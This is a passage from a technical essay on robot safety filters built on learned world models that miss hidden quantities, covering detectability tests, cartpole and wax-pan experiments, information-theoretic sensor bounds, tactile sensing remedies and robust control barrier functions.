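1. Find all directions of the physical state that never show up in $z$, now or later. These are the vectors $v$ for which $CA^kv=0$ for every $k=0,1,2,\dots$
2. Among them, keep the directions that grow over time.
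3. Check whether the safety margin changes along any of the remaining directions, by multiplying each one by the gradient of $h$.

If every product is zero, the system is what Mootz and colleagues call safety-detectable, and any barrier that meets the conditions of their theorem carries over with a finite margin. Otherwise, no continuous certificate exists. In the two-variable system with $c=0$ and negative $a$, the growing hidden direction is the $x_2$ axis. The margin falls by $\ell$ per unit along this axis, so the system fails the test. The same system passes with the margin $h=1-x_1$, because $x_2$ can then grow without affecting safety.

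The test applies only if the visible part of the state stays bounded and every hidden direction either shrinks or grows exponentially. A coasting cart doesn't meet the second condition, because its position changes steadily rather than exponentially. In such cases, an engineer has to examine the reachable fiber directly.

Passing the test also doesn't rule out problems caused by the filter itself. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) studies barrier-based filters whose corrections can drive the system's internal states out of bounds, and gives conditions under which these states stay bounded. The failure that Mootz and colleagues describe happens with zero input, so it doesn't require a correction from the filter.

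### The cart and the pole

The cartpole is a standard test problem in which a cart moves back and forth on a track to balance a hinged pole. Mootz and colleagues define safety as keeping the cart within 2 metres of the centre of the track, so $h=1-|p|/2$ for a cart at position $p$. They first used an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but discards the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart but not on either of the discarded values, so the latent model loses no accuracy.

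In two simulated runs, the pole started at the same small tilt. One cart started at rest in the centre, and the other started at 1.5 metres, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latent states, actions and prediction errors were identical in both runs. The second cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and the first left it at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. During the seven seconds between, only the first cart was safe, but nothing computed from the latent history could distinguish the two runs.

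They then trained 60 small encoders that compress the four numbers of the physical state into two. All of them learned to predict their own latent motion and to imitate an expert controller. Half also had a safety-readout loss, an extra training penalty

$$w_s\,(R_z z-p)^2,$$

which is large when a linear map $R_z$ cannot recover the cart's position from the latent state. The penalty doesn't ask the encoder to preserve everything, only the one signal that decides safety. One encoder trained without it drove the cart off the track, and the comparison leaves it out.

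| Measure | Without safety readout | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in recovered cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average latent-model error $\gamma$ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound counts as usable here if some part of the barrier's range remains after subtracting both margins. The barrier can never exceed 1, and without the readout, the median defect of 0.803 and the average model-error margin of 0.195 add up to almost that much. Choosing encoders by their prediction error would, if anything, have favored the group without the readout. In this test, the encoders with the readout preserved the missing signal and still imitated the expert just as well as the others.

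The figure of 29 out of 30 is for $\alpha=4$, a rate the designer chooses. The count falls to 19 at $\alpha=2$ and to 3 at $\alpha=1$, because a slower rate enlarges the margin for model error. For the plain encoders, the count is zero at every rate tested.

All 59 remaining controllers kept the cart on the track, including the 29 whose bound guarantees nothing, so these counts also do not measure how safely the carts drove. The excluded encoder better shows what a large defect can do. In one of its runs, the cart reached the end of the track while the latent barrier was still 0.26.

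The encoders in these experiments received the true physical state as input, and their training used exact derivatives and an expert that could observe the full state. A robot that learns its world model from camera images has none of these. Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins from recorded runs, and their estimates of the defect can be too high or too low, so even the good encoders have no certificate. They also did not build a filter. The theory assumes an encoder without memory, which excludes recurrent models such as Dreamer. Memory would not help if the hidden direction never affects the latent state, but it could help in the more common case where it has a slight effect.

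### The bottle, where the harm is bounded

The opaque bottle does not meet the three conditions, because its fill level does not grow and spilling the rice does limited harm. The safety margin of a full bottle serves as a certificate, but using it means refusing to tilt empty bottles, and a general theorem shows that no filter design can avoid this.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider any gate that admits or rejects proposed actions. Suppose a tilt is safe in one physical state and unsafe in another. Let $p_{\text{refuse}}$ be the probability that the gate refuses the tilt when it is safe, and $p_{\text{accept}}$ the probability that it accepts the tilt when it is unsafe. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the information that the gate receives in the two states, which is the largest difference in probability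 that any event can have between them. Then

$$p_{\text{accept}}+p_{\text{refuse}}+d\ \ge\ 1 .$$

The gate accepts the tilt of an empty bottle with probability $1-p_{\text{refuse}}$. If the bottle is full instead, the probability of any decision changes by at most $d$, so the gate accepts the tilt with probability at least $1-p_{\text{refuse}}-d$.

If the camera image is the same for both bottles, $d$ is zero, and a gate that accepts only 12 percent of tilts with a full bottle also accepts only 12 percent of the same tilts with an empty one. The inequality can also be used to specify a new sensor. To accept 90 percent of safe tilts and only 1 percent of unsafe ones, the gate needs information with $d\ge0.89$. The theorem applies to a fixed way of probing, so lifting the bottle before deciding can raise $d$. The theorem does not limit a gate that can admit an action that is useful and safe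 in both states, such as pouring over a bowl large enough to catch whatever comes out.

### Growth that is partly visible

Between a quantity that is entirely hidden and one that is plainly visible lies the case where a sensor provides some information about something that grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, prove that the sensor has to supply information at least as fast as the uncertainty expands. For a linear system that advances in steps, the required rate in bits per step is

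$$R_{\text{exp}}=\sum_{|\lambda_i|\ge1}\log_2|\lambda_i| ,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the factors by which the unstable parts of the state multiply at each step. A deviation that doubles every step requires one bit per step. With less, no estimator can keep its average squared error bounded, and no controller can keep the state bounded in that sense either.

The rate is hard to compute exactly, but Li and colleagues give an upper bound for sensors with additive noise. If a sensor has Gaussian noise and saturates so that its total output variance never exceeds twice its noise variance, it delivers at most half a bit per step. That is too little to control the doubling deviation, and we can establish this without any simulation or training.

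Passing this check is weak evidence that the robot will perform well. In the linear case with Gaussian noise, their equations imply that an estimator can follow the doubling deviation however faintly it shows in the measurement. But when there is little other disturbance, halving the deviation's contribution to the measurement doubles the typical error. If the hidden quantity shows only faintly, the system may pass the check and still have an error far larger than the safety margin. The criterion also requires control of every unstable part of the state, including parts that don't affect safety.

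### The best any controller can do with a given sensor

A sensor can limit performance even when the system is stable. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) computes an upper limit on the reward that any controller can achieve with a given sensor, whatever the controller's architecture, training or computing power. The method builds on Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for guessing a signal from a noisy observation.

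For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the calculation needs two numbers. One is $R^\perp$, the best expected reward of an action chosen without looking at the sensor. The other is $I(o;s)$, the mutual information between the observation and the state, which measures how much one tells about the other. The best achievable reward $R^\star$ then satisfies

$$R^\star\ \le\ \sup\Bigl\{p\in[0,1]:\ p\log_2\frac{p}{R^\perp}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-R^\perp}\ \le\ I(o;s)\Bigr\}.$$

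The proof compares the real robot with an imaginary one that runs the same controller but receives observations unrelated to its surroundings. The imaginary robot can do no better than the best action chosen without information about the surroundings, and the information in the real robot's observations limits how much it can improve on that action.

Suppose half the bottles are full, and success means tilting the empty ones and keeping the full ones upright. A blind rule succeeds half the time, and no rule can do better if the sensor provides no information about the fill level. With 0.14 bits of information, the limit on the success rate rises to about 0.72, and a rate of 0.99 takes at least 0.92 bits. This calculation treats the fill level as the whole state. If the state also includes the position of the plate, the camera's information about the plate counts too, and the limit can rise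 to 1 even though the camera cannot see into the bottle. An engineer who applies the method to hidden state should therefore define the state narrowly.

In the example most relevant to safety, a simulated robot has to pass six randomly placed cylinders. It uses a noisy depth sensor to choose one of ten fixed movements, and its expected reward is the probability of not colliding. With a sensor that measures distance along 5 rays, no controller can exceed 0.79, so at least 21 percent of attempts end in a collision regardless of the software. This limit holds with 95 percent confidence because it was estimated from samples. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor achieved about 0.86, above the 5-ray limit, which shows that the denser sensor is better for this task.

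A robot can sometimes perform well with little information. In another example, a robot must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The fixed sequence left, right, right uses no sensor readings, yet it reaches the goal from every possible starting position and earns an expected reward of 3.425. With a sensor that reports positions at random, the computed upper limit on expected reward is 3.5, only slightly higher.

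These limits can show that a sensor is inadequate, but they cannot prove that it is adequate because even the best controller may perform well below them. The calculation also requires a correct probability model of the sensor and a finite set of actions. For tasks with several steps, it enumerates sequences of actions, which restricts it to short horizons.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) removes some of these restrictions and addresses a less obvious weakness. The earlier method computes the sensor's information as if the robot were following a fixed plan. Without feedback, the state spreads out, so the sensor appears to provide a lot of information. A good controller keeps the state close to its target, where the same noisy sensor provides much less. The earlier method therefore overestimates the sensor's information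 when feedback works well.

Their version bounds cost from below. Let $J$ be the total cost of a run, $u$ a fixed sequence of actions and $\bar I$ the most information that the sensor can supply during the run, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The lowest expected cost of any controller satisfies

$$J^\star\ \ge\ \sup_{\beta>0}\Bigl\{\inf_u\Bigl(-\tfrac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\beta J(u)}\bigr]\Bigr)-\frac{\bar I}{\beta}\Bigr\}.$$

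The expression in round brackets, which physicists call a free energy, is an average that gives extra weight to low-cost outcomes. As $\beta$ increases, the deduction for information shrinks, but this average falls from near the ordinary average cost towards the lowest possible cost. The bound uses the $\beta$ that gives the highest result. The earlier Fano-type bound is a special case, and the new one allows unbounded costs and continuous actions.

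The refinement then uses the bound to tighten itself. A low cost requires a concentrated state, which limits $\bar I$ and so raises the lower bound on cost. Pacelli and Theodorou prove that this loop has exactly one consistent solution, and a simple interval search finds it. They tested the refined bound on a simulated car that follows a figure of eight and senses its position but not its heading. At the lowest noise level, the refined bound was about 10 percent of the cost that a standard controller achieved. Without the refinement, the bound was negative and therefore gave no information.

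On a one-dimensional problem whose optimal cost is known, the refined bound reached more than half of that cost when the standard deviation of the sensor noise was about 2, and more than 80 percent when it was about 10. Both noise levels are very high for this system, whose state typically strays only about 0.3 from its target without any control. The bound is therefore tightest when the sensor is too noisy to help much, and it is far from the optimal cost for the good sensors an engineer would consider.

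Pacelli and Theodorou's methods for limiting the information are also harder to apply to safety, because they rely on a cost function that grows with the square of the deviation from the target. A count of collisions does not grow that way, so the older bound, which uses a finite list of actions, is still the more direct tool for the probability of harm.

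## Measuring what the model misses and restoring it

An engineer can measure how much a world model misses if some recordings include the true value of the hidden quantity. A borrowed thermal camera, a kitchen scale or a person who labels the outcomes can supply that value. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a version of their wax-pan study, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) propose one measurement for the observations and another for the model's predictions.

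### Information in the observations

Let $Y$ be the safety label of a recorded moment and $X$ the observation at that moment. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the observation, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

Computing $H(Y\mid X)$ would require the true probability of danger for each image, which nobody knows. The probabilities $q(y\mid x)$ from any classifier can take their place, because the resulting average penalty is never smaller than the true remaining uncertainty. This gives a lower bound:

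$$I(Y;X)\ \ge\ H(Y)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(Y\mid X)\bigr].$$

To compute it, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Take recordings that the world model has not seen in training, and label each moment safe or unsafe with an instrument that measures the hidden quantity. Split them into training, calibration and test parts by whole runs, because neighbouring frames are near copies of each other.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a linear probe on its output. The probe is a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers, converted into a probability that the moment is unsafe.
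3. On the calibration part, rescale the probe's output by a single factor so that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. An overconfident probe would otherwise pay so heavily for its mistakes that the bound came out too low.
4. On the test part, average $-\log q$ for the true labels, subtract the result from $H(Y)$ and divide by $H(Y)$.

The result is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the probe can remove. It ranges from 0, where the probe removes none, to 1, where the observation determines the label.

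Accuracy is a poor substitute because unsafe moments are usually rare. Suppose one moment in ten is unsafe. A probe that ignores the image and always outputs a risk of 10 percent in effect answers "safe" every time, so it is right 90 percent of the time but provides no information. Another probe outputs a risk of 50 percent for a fifth of the moments, including all the unsafe ones, and zero for the rest. Its accuracy is also 90 percent, but it removes 57 percent of the uncertainty about whether a moment is unsafe. A filter based on it could avoid intervening in four fifths of the moments without missing an unsafe one.

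In the wax experiment, a Franka arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and could move it only up and down. An operator steered the arm through 180 runs, some safe and some unsafe, while a colour camera and an infrared camera on the wrist recorded the wax. The team trained the world models on 140 runs. Of the other 40, it used 32 to train the probes, 4 to calibrate them and 4 to test them. The probes removed 22.1% of the uncertainty with colour images, 80.1% with infrared images and 85.3% with both. The two cameras look much more alike when compared by probe accuracy, which was 87.0% with colour and 96.9% with infrared.

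The infrared result also shows how far the bound can fall below the true share. Kim and colleagues computed the safety labels from the infrared images, so those images determine the labels almost completely and the true share should be close to 1. The test set had only four runs, so a difference as small as that between 0.801 and 0.853 means little. The difference between 0.221 and 0.801 is more convincing, partly because a simulation with 400 test runs produced a similar difference.

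A linear probe may score low because the image lacks the information, because the encoder dropped it, or because the probe is too simple to read it. An engineer can narrow down the cause by training a larger network on the raw images with the same labels. If that network does much better, the image contains the information and the encoder or the probe is at fault. If it does no better, the image probably lacks the information, though an even larger network or more data could show otherwise.

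A probe can also score well for the wrong reason. If the full bottles in the recordings all came from one shelf, it may have learned to recognize the shelf. Matched pairs avoid this problem. For their navigation task, Mootz and colleagues simulated 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position. They divided the distance between the two latent states in a pair by the typical distance between latent states from different pairs. For the world model's encoder, the ratio was about 0.00001, so the block's position had almost no effect on the latent state, although the camera image showed it. A kitchen laboratory can run the same test by swapping a full bottle for an empty one while the arm holds its pose. If the raw images also match, the camera did not capture the difference, so the encoder could not have preserved it.

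### Failures in imagined rollouts

The measurement above would find nothing wrong with the pouring arm's camera, because a spill is visible once it has happened. Finding a prediction gap takes a test of the model's predictions:

1. Give the world model a few recorded steps of observations and actions. Kim and colleagues used five.
2. Withhold all further observations and feed in only the recorded actions. They used 16 steps, which cover about five seconds in the wax experiment.
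3. Apply the failure classifier to every predicted latent state and compare its answers with what happened in the recording.
4. Count missed failures and false alarms separately, and repeat the count for the fallback policy's own manoeuvres.

The last step matters because a single score can hide the error that causes the harm. Kim and colleagues summarize the comparison with the F1 score, which combines the share of "safe" answers that were right with the share of safe moments that the model labelled safe. On the wax recordings, the colour-only model scored 0.899 and the model with both cameras scored 0.986. About 90 percent of the moments were safe, so a rule that always answers "safe" would score about 0.95, higher than the colour-only model.

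Counted separately, the errors show that both models missed about a fifth of the unsafe moments. The colour-only model also classified 16 percent of the safe moments as unsafe, while the model with both cameras did so for less than 1 percent. On this test, the thermal camera therefore removed most of the false alarms but did not reduce missed failures. The colour-only model's false alarms included a lift of the pan. A fallback policy that learns in such rollouts is penalized for lifting, which explains why the colour-only filter usually left the pan on the hotplate.

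The same mechanism affected a vehicle simulated by Kim and colleagues, which heats up while it is on a circular hot plate. Its colour image revealed overheating only after the vehicle had left the plate. They trained the world model on 4,000 runs with random actions, and the colour-only version achieved an F1 score of 0.927 in open-loop prediction. But when the vehicle started at rest on the plate, the safety policy kept it there, because the model's rollouts registered a failure only once the damage was visible in the colour image, and leaving would have made it visible. With the version that also used an infrared image, the vehicle accelerated off the plate. Random actions were apparently too weak a test of the model, since training a policy inside a model steers it towards exactly those states that the model wrongly rates as safe.

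For rice pouring, the team based the world model on DINO-WM's design, with pretrained encoders for the camera and a tactile sensor in the gripper. The predictor received three recorded frames, the arm's position and the planned actions. The colour-only version had the same architecture but received zeros instead of touch data, so a difference in model size cannot explain the results. A diffusion policy, which generates short action sequences by gradually refining random noise, proposed 16 actions at a time, just over a second of movement. The world model predicted eight frames for each sequence, and the filter used the highest failure probability among them.

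With the colour-only model, an engineer who set the failure-probability threshold at 0.2 because it seemed sensible would have accepted most of the spills. Calibration on recorded spills lowered this model's threshold to 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the version with touch. Engineers can't read either threshold as an actual probability of failure, because the team never calibrated the classifier's output itself.

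An engineer can apply the information measure to a prediction gap by redefining the label $Y$ as "this action sequence ends in a spill" and giving the probe the planned actions along with the current observation. If empty and full bottles look alike, are equally common in the recordings and get the same tilts, an image-based probe should then correctly score close to zero.

### Repairing an encoder

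If the observation contains the quantity and the encoder drops it, the robot needs no new hardware. For the cart and the pole, an extra training penalty that asked for the cart's position was enough. It helps to know which quantity to ask for. Toso and colleagues propose a more general remedy that requires no safety labels. During training, an additional network $D$ receives the first and last latent states of a window of $H$ steps and has to reconstruct all the actions in between. Its loss is

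$$\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl\lVert [D(z_0,z_H)]_t-a_t\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

If the encoder discarded a direction in which the actions push the physical state, two different action sequences could end in the same latent state, and $D$ could not distinguish them. For linear systems and sufficiently varied actions, Toso and colleagues prove that the loss can be zero only if the encoder keeps every direction that the actions can reach within $H$ steps, including every unstable direction they can reach. In practice the loss rarely gets to zero, because the latent state would need at least as many numbers as the whole action sequence, so training on it encourages the encoder to keep these directions but doesn't guarantee that it will.

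On a cartpole observed through images and motion sensors, a linear feedback controller designed on the ordinary world model failed in all ten trials, while one designed on the model trained with the extra loss succeeded in all ten. Planners that search over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with the ordinary model, so the ordinary encoder had kept more information than the linear controller's failure suggests. On a simulated two-legged robot, search-based planning moved the walker forward 0.06 and 0.66 metres with the two ordinary models and 9.15 metres with the model trained with the extra loss. A planner using the true dynamics covered 14.43 metres.

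The remedy preserves what the robot's actions can change, but they cannot change many dangerous things, such as the position of a fixed block in a maze or how full a closed bottle is. Mootz and colleagues trained their navigation model with this same loss, and its latent state did not retain the block.

They also tried two ways of using safety labels. When they added label prediction to the world model's training, the filter gave the correct pair of decisions in only 10 percent of the scene pairs. A separate small encoder, trained only on the safety labels and placed beside the unchanged world model, raised this to 86 percent. This may be because the block matters to only a small part of the combined training loss, while the separate encoder has nothing else to learn. The comparison used one simulated maze and a single training run of each world model, so the poor result of joint training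 may not carry over to other robots. The separate encoder is still worth trying first because it leaves the planner unchanged.

### Adding touch, force or heat at run time

When the observation lacks the quantity, the most direct remedy is to add a sensor that measures it, such as the thermal camera for the wax or the tactile sensor for the bottle.

Several research groups built world models around touch and force in 2026, mostly to make robots more capable. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) combines a camera view of the scene with four fingertip sensors that film how a soft surface deforms. Its predictor forecasts the next visual and tactile states together. If two camera frames of a hand around a cup are identical, the touch data determine whether the rollout shows the cup rising or staying on the table.

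The team trained this model and a camera-only counterpart on 124 demonstrations of about 40 seconds each, including failed attempts. In rollouts, the touch model's predicted paths for moving objects deviated from the real paths by a third less than the camera-only model's. Objects that nothing was pushing drifted 29 percent less on average in its predictions, although they drifted slightly more in one of the five tasks. Planning on a real robot improved by up to 35 percent, but the size of that gain is uncertain because there were only five trials per task.

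A larger comparison gives reasons for caution about touch. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ContactWorld*, kept the model architecture, training and planner fixed and varied only the sensory input. They used 12 simulated tasks and 900 trials on two physical robots. On one robot, they processed the output of a single tactile sensor in two ways, as raw images of the sensor's surface and as a field of force-like vectors calculated from them:

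| Task on the physical robot | 3D camera only | With tactile images | With tactile force field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 2 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Removing an elastic clip | 9 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Turning a valve | 11 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sorting balls | 16 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The force field is computed from the same sensor as the images, so the advantage comes from how the data enter the model. On the other robot, adding a pressure sensor raised success at inserting a peg from 13 to 22 of 30 when the model used an ordinary front camera, but lowered it from 18 to 17 with a 3D camera. In simulation, adding the force field to the 3D camera raised average success from 32.1 to 36.1 percent, while adding tactile images lowered it to 30.7 percent, even though the images slowed the growth of prediction errors more. Choosing between these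 two inputs by prediction error would therefore have led to the lower success rate.

None of these figures measures safety. A robot can complete more tasks and still accept as many dangerous actions as before, so a new sensor must be tested with the same two diagnostics, using labels for the harm in question.

The timing of force readings also matters. The pouring arm senses the bottle's weight when it lifts it, but the dangerous tilt may come much later. If the tactile signal changes as the arm moves, a model without memory can lose this information before the tilt. *CW-WAM* (2026) describes a model with a long-term memory for wrenches (combined force and torque readings) and reports that it adapts its motion to the load it has sensed. Contact forces, by contrast, can be measured only once the gripper is already pressing. *FAWAM* (2026) therefore trains its action model to also predict future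 forces, and *TacForeSight* (2026) predicts touch a short time ahead from force and torque at the wrist. *OmniVTA* (2026) adds a controller that compares predicted with measured touch 60 times per second and corrects the difference. This can limit an unexpected force but cannot prevent the first contact.

A sensor is also of little use if training doesn't teach the controller to act on its readings. In *Tacinf* (2026), three policies received touch data in different forms but were not trained on force targets. Each succeeded in 1 percent of attempts when the task required gentle handling. Most of the improvement came from training on fingertip-force targets and from an interface that could carry them out. Also giving the policy touch data usually helped further. For the pouring arm, this suggests checking that the weight changes the filter's decision as well as that it reaches the filter's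 input.

### Using the extra sensor only in training

Thermal cameras and tactile pads cost money, wear out and need wiring. Kim and colleagues tested whether a robot could benefit from the infrared camera if it was used only during training. They changed the wax model's training so that the encoder received only colour images, while the decoder, which reconstructs observations from the latent state, had to produce both colour and infrared images. In operation, the filter again used only colour images.

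| Wax experiment | Colour only | Colour, with infrared in training | Colour and infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uncertainty that the probe removed | 0.221 | 0.15 | 0.853 |
| Safe moments classified as unsafe, after five recorded steps | 15% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Wrong answers in 16-step prediction | 17% | 10% | 2% |
| Trials in which the arm lifted the pan | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Time of intervention | Often early, varies widely | Often early, varies widely | Just before the limit |

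The lift rate rose from 15 to 100 percent, but the first row did not improve, and it could not have. Everything in the latent state comes from past observations and actions, so

$$I(Y_t;z_t)\ \le\ I(Y_t;\,o_{1:t},a_{1:t-1}),$$

whatever the training objective. Supervision can bring the left side closer to the right side, but the right side depends on the sensors that the robot carries. The probe looked at single images, whereas the world model also has a memory, so the latent state can contain more than the probe's result suggests. How long the pan has been on the hotplate is one such clue.

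The arm learned to lift the pan reliably without being able to tell its temperature, because lifting cools the pan, or at least slows its heating, at any temperature. Infrared recordings from many runs are enough to teach this effect. But the right time to lift depends on how hot this particular pan is now, which no amount of training on other pans can reveal. The model can learn only that pans that looked like this one, after a similar history, ranged from cool to dangerously hot. A cautious filter therefore has to make the arm lift early, at a time that varies with whatever weak visual clues the wax provides.

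This remedy works well if one action is safe for every value of the hidden quantity that the observations allow, and if taking that action too early does little harm. Lifting a pan of wax too soon only delays the melting. Similarly, the pouring arm can learn from tactile recordings that holding a bottle upright prevents spills, and it will then hold empty bottles upright too. The learned timing also depends on the training conditions. On a more powerful hotplate, the wax could overheat before the usual visual cues appeared, so a robot that acted early enough in the laboratory could act too late.

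The 20 successful lifts don't establish reliability either. If the trials were independent, they show with 95 percent confidence only that the robot would succeed at least 86 percent of the time under those conditions.

Other research applies the idea to touch and force. In *ForceLDM* (2026), the teacher has access to future forces and image motion, and a student policy learns to extract the relevant cues from current observations. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) uses forces estimated from images as training labels, so the robot needs no contact sensor in operation. *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026) generates artificial tactile signals from the camera image while the robot works, which recovers a substantial part of the benefit of real touch.

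A safety case needs to label the artificial touch signal carefully, because it looks like a sensor reading but is computed from the camera image. Two bottles that look the same produce the same signal, so it cannot reveal whether one of them is full. The signal may make the information in the image easier for a policy to use, but an engineer who treated it as an independent measurement would be counting the camera's evidence twice.

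### Acting to find out

A robot can sometimes get the missing information with the equipment it already has. In one task from *IMBench* (2026), a manipulation benchmark, the robot has to sort three identical-looking cubes by mass. They weigh 50, 100 and 200 grams, and one wrong placement ends the attempt. Only the force and torque at the wrist during a lift distinguish the cubes, so the robot has to lift each one before deciding where to put it.

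Weighing a bottle works the same way, and a short calculation shows how precise it has to be. Suppose the readings for empty bottles and for bottles with the lightest load that matters have averages $\Delta$ apart and the same Gaussian spread $\sigma$. A weight threshold that accepts 90 percent of the empty bottles and only 1 percent of the loaded ones requires

$$\Delta\ \ge\ (1.28+2.33)\,\sigma\ \approx\ 3.6\,\sigma .$$

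A load of 100 grams adds about 0.98 newtons, so $\sigma$ can be at most 0.27 newtons, the weight of about 28 grams. This allowance has to cover both sensor noise and differences in weight between empty bottles. Empty bottles from two suppliers can differ by more than 28 grams, so a heavy empty bottle and a light one with some rice in it can give the same reading. The robot then also has to recognize the type of bottle or shake it.

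A probe changes the physical state it is meant to measure. In the example given in *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026), lifting a bottle can reveal whether it is empty, but also changes how the gripper holds it. In one run in *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model loosened its grip on a lifted object to test how hard it was. The object began to slip, and the model had to restore the grip before it could classify the object. If the object had been a glass bottle, a slower recovery could have let it fall and break.

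The probe therefore needs its own safety argument, which must hold before the robot knows the result. To weigh a bottle, the robot must grip firmly enough to hold a full one and gently enough not to crush the thinnest one, and it should lift the bottle only slightly and keep it upright. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review of how robots move to see better, describes physical probing as most appropriate when moving the camera cannot safely supply the evidence and the expected information justifies disturbing the scene. A planner that keeps a belief over the hidden state can weigh this trade-off explicitly. A fixed rule such as "lift every opaque bottle before tilting it" is easier to verify but adds a second or two per bottle.

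### Choosing a remedy

Engineers should try the easiest repairs first. If a network trained on the raw observations can predict the danger, or if matched scenes produce clearly different images, the observations already contain the needed information. The engineer should then repair the encoder, and adding a separate safety encoder avoids retraining the planner. If the danger is visible only in earlier frames, such as a video of someone filling the bottle, the model needs a memory long enough to cover those frames and a training objective that makes it retain what they show.

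If the information is absent from the whole history, the choice depends on whether the hidden value changes what the robot should do. If one fallback action is safe in every case and using it early barely interferes with the task, training with a temporary sensor may be enough, as it was for the wax. If caution would prevent the robot from doing its task, as when it refuses to pour from any opaque bottle, the robot needs to measure the hidden value during operation.

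A probe can provide that measurement if the quantity doesn't change afterwards. The contents of a closed bottle stay the same at least until someone else picks it up. Temperature and contact force can change during a single movement, so a permanent sensor is better for measuring them. A permanent sensor is also necessary if no probe is safe in the worst case. For example, a cart should not roll forward, even a little, to check whether someone is lying under it.

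After the repair, the engineer should repeat both diagnostics with the sensors the robot will use in deployment. A weighing arm's measurements may still be off by 28 grams and a tactile pad's by a fraction of a newton, and a safety bound has to allow for these errors.

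## Barrier functions with bounded unknown forces and contacts

A robot can stay safe without measuring a hidden quantity if its designer can bound the quantity's effect and leave room for the worst case. Control engineers often do this with control barrier functions, which turn a safe region into a limit on each action. Researchers also learn such functions in a latent state or define them on beliefs, but the methods below use named physical variables such as distance, speed and mass. A simple example that can be worked through by hand is a cart rolling towards a shelf while someone may be pushing it from behind.

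### The condition for known dynamics

Suppose the state changes at the rate $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action. The designer describes the safe region with a function $h$ that is non-negative inside it and negative outside. In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo found the condition for a system never to leave such a region: whenever $h=0$, $h$ must not be decreasing. A controller that followed only this rule could wait until the last moment. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the modern version, which applies throughout the region. In its simplest form, it reads

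$$\dot h=\nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \alpha>0 .$$

If this holds at all times, then $h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a system that starts safe stays safe. The condition is linear in $u$, so a filter can quickly find the permitted action closest to the nominal policy's action. Some earlier methods instead required $\dot h\ge0$ everywhere, which would prevent the cart from approaching the shelf at all.

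Let the cart have a mass of 10 kg and a braking force $u$ of up to 50 N. Its gap to the shelf is $s$ and its speed towards the shelf is $v$, so $\dot s=-v$ and $\dot v=-u/10$. The obvious choice $h=s$ doesn't work, because $\dot h=-v$ does not depend on the brakes. The function has to include the stopping distance. Full braking slows the cart by 5 m/s², so it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, and

$$h=s-\frac{v^2}{10},\qquad \dot h=v\Bigl(\frac{u}{50}-1\Bigr),\qquad u\ \ge\ 50\Bigl(1-\frac{\alpha h}{v}\Bigr).$$

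At 1 m/s and with $\alpha=2$ per second, the filter requires no braking at a gap of 0.6 m, at least 30 N at 0.3 m and the full 50 N at 0.1 m.

The guarantee assumes that the dynamics model is exact, that the filter receives the true state, and that at every state in the safe region some available action satisfies the condition. It also assumes that $f$ and $g$ are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state they change at most in proportion to the change in state. Hidden forces make the model inexact, estimation errors give the filter the wrong state, and impacts violate the Lipschitz assumption.

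### Adding an unknown push

Now someone may push the cart towards the shelf with a force $w$ of up to 20 N. The rate of change becomes

$$\dot h=v\Bigl(\frac{u-w}{50}-1\Bigr),$$

which can be as low as $-0.4\,v$ at the boundary even with full braking. A cart that brakes fully from 1 m/s at a gap of 0.10 m then hits the shelf at 0.63 m/s.

Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, state the robust condition for a system $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u+p(x)d$, whose unknown input $d$ can take any value in a disturbance set $\mathcal{D}$:

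$$\nabla h\cdot(f+g\,u)+\min_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\ \nabla h\cdot p\,d\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h .$$

The filter must choose one action that works for every $d$ in the set, because the push is unknown when the filter acts. If the set is closed, bounded and convex, the minimum over $d$ is easy to compute and replaces infinitely many conditions with one.

The old $h$ fails this test, so the designer has to build a new one from the deceleration that the brakes can guarantee, which is $(50-20)/10=3$ m/s². This gives

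$$h=s-\frac{v^2}{6},\qquad u\ \ge\ 50-\frac{30\,\alpha h}{v}.$$

The required force never exceeds 50 N while $h$ is non-negative. From 1 m/s, the cart needs 0.17 m to stop, no matter how the push varies within its limit.

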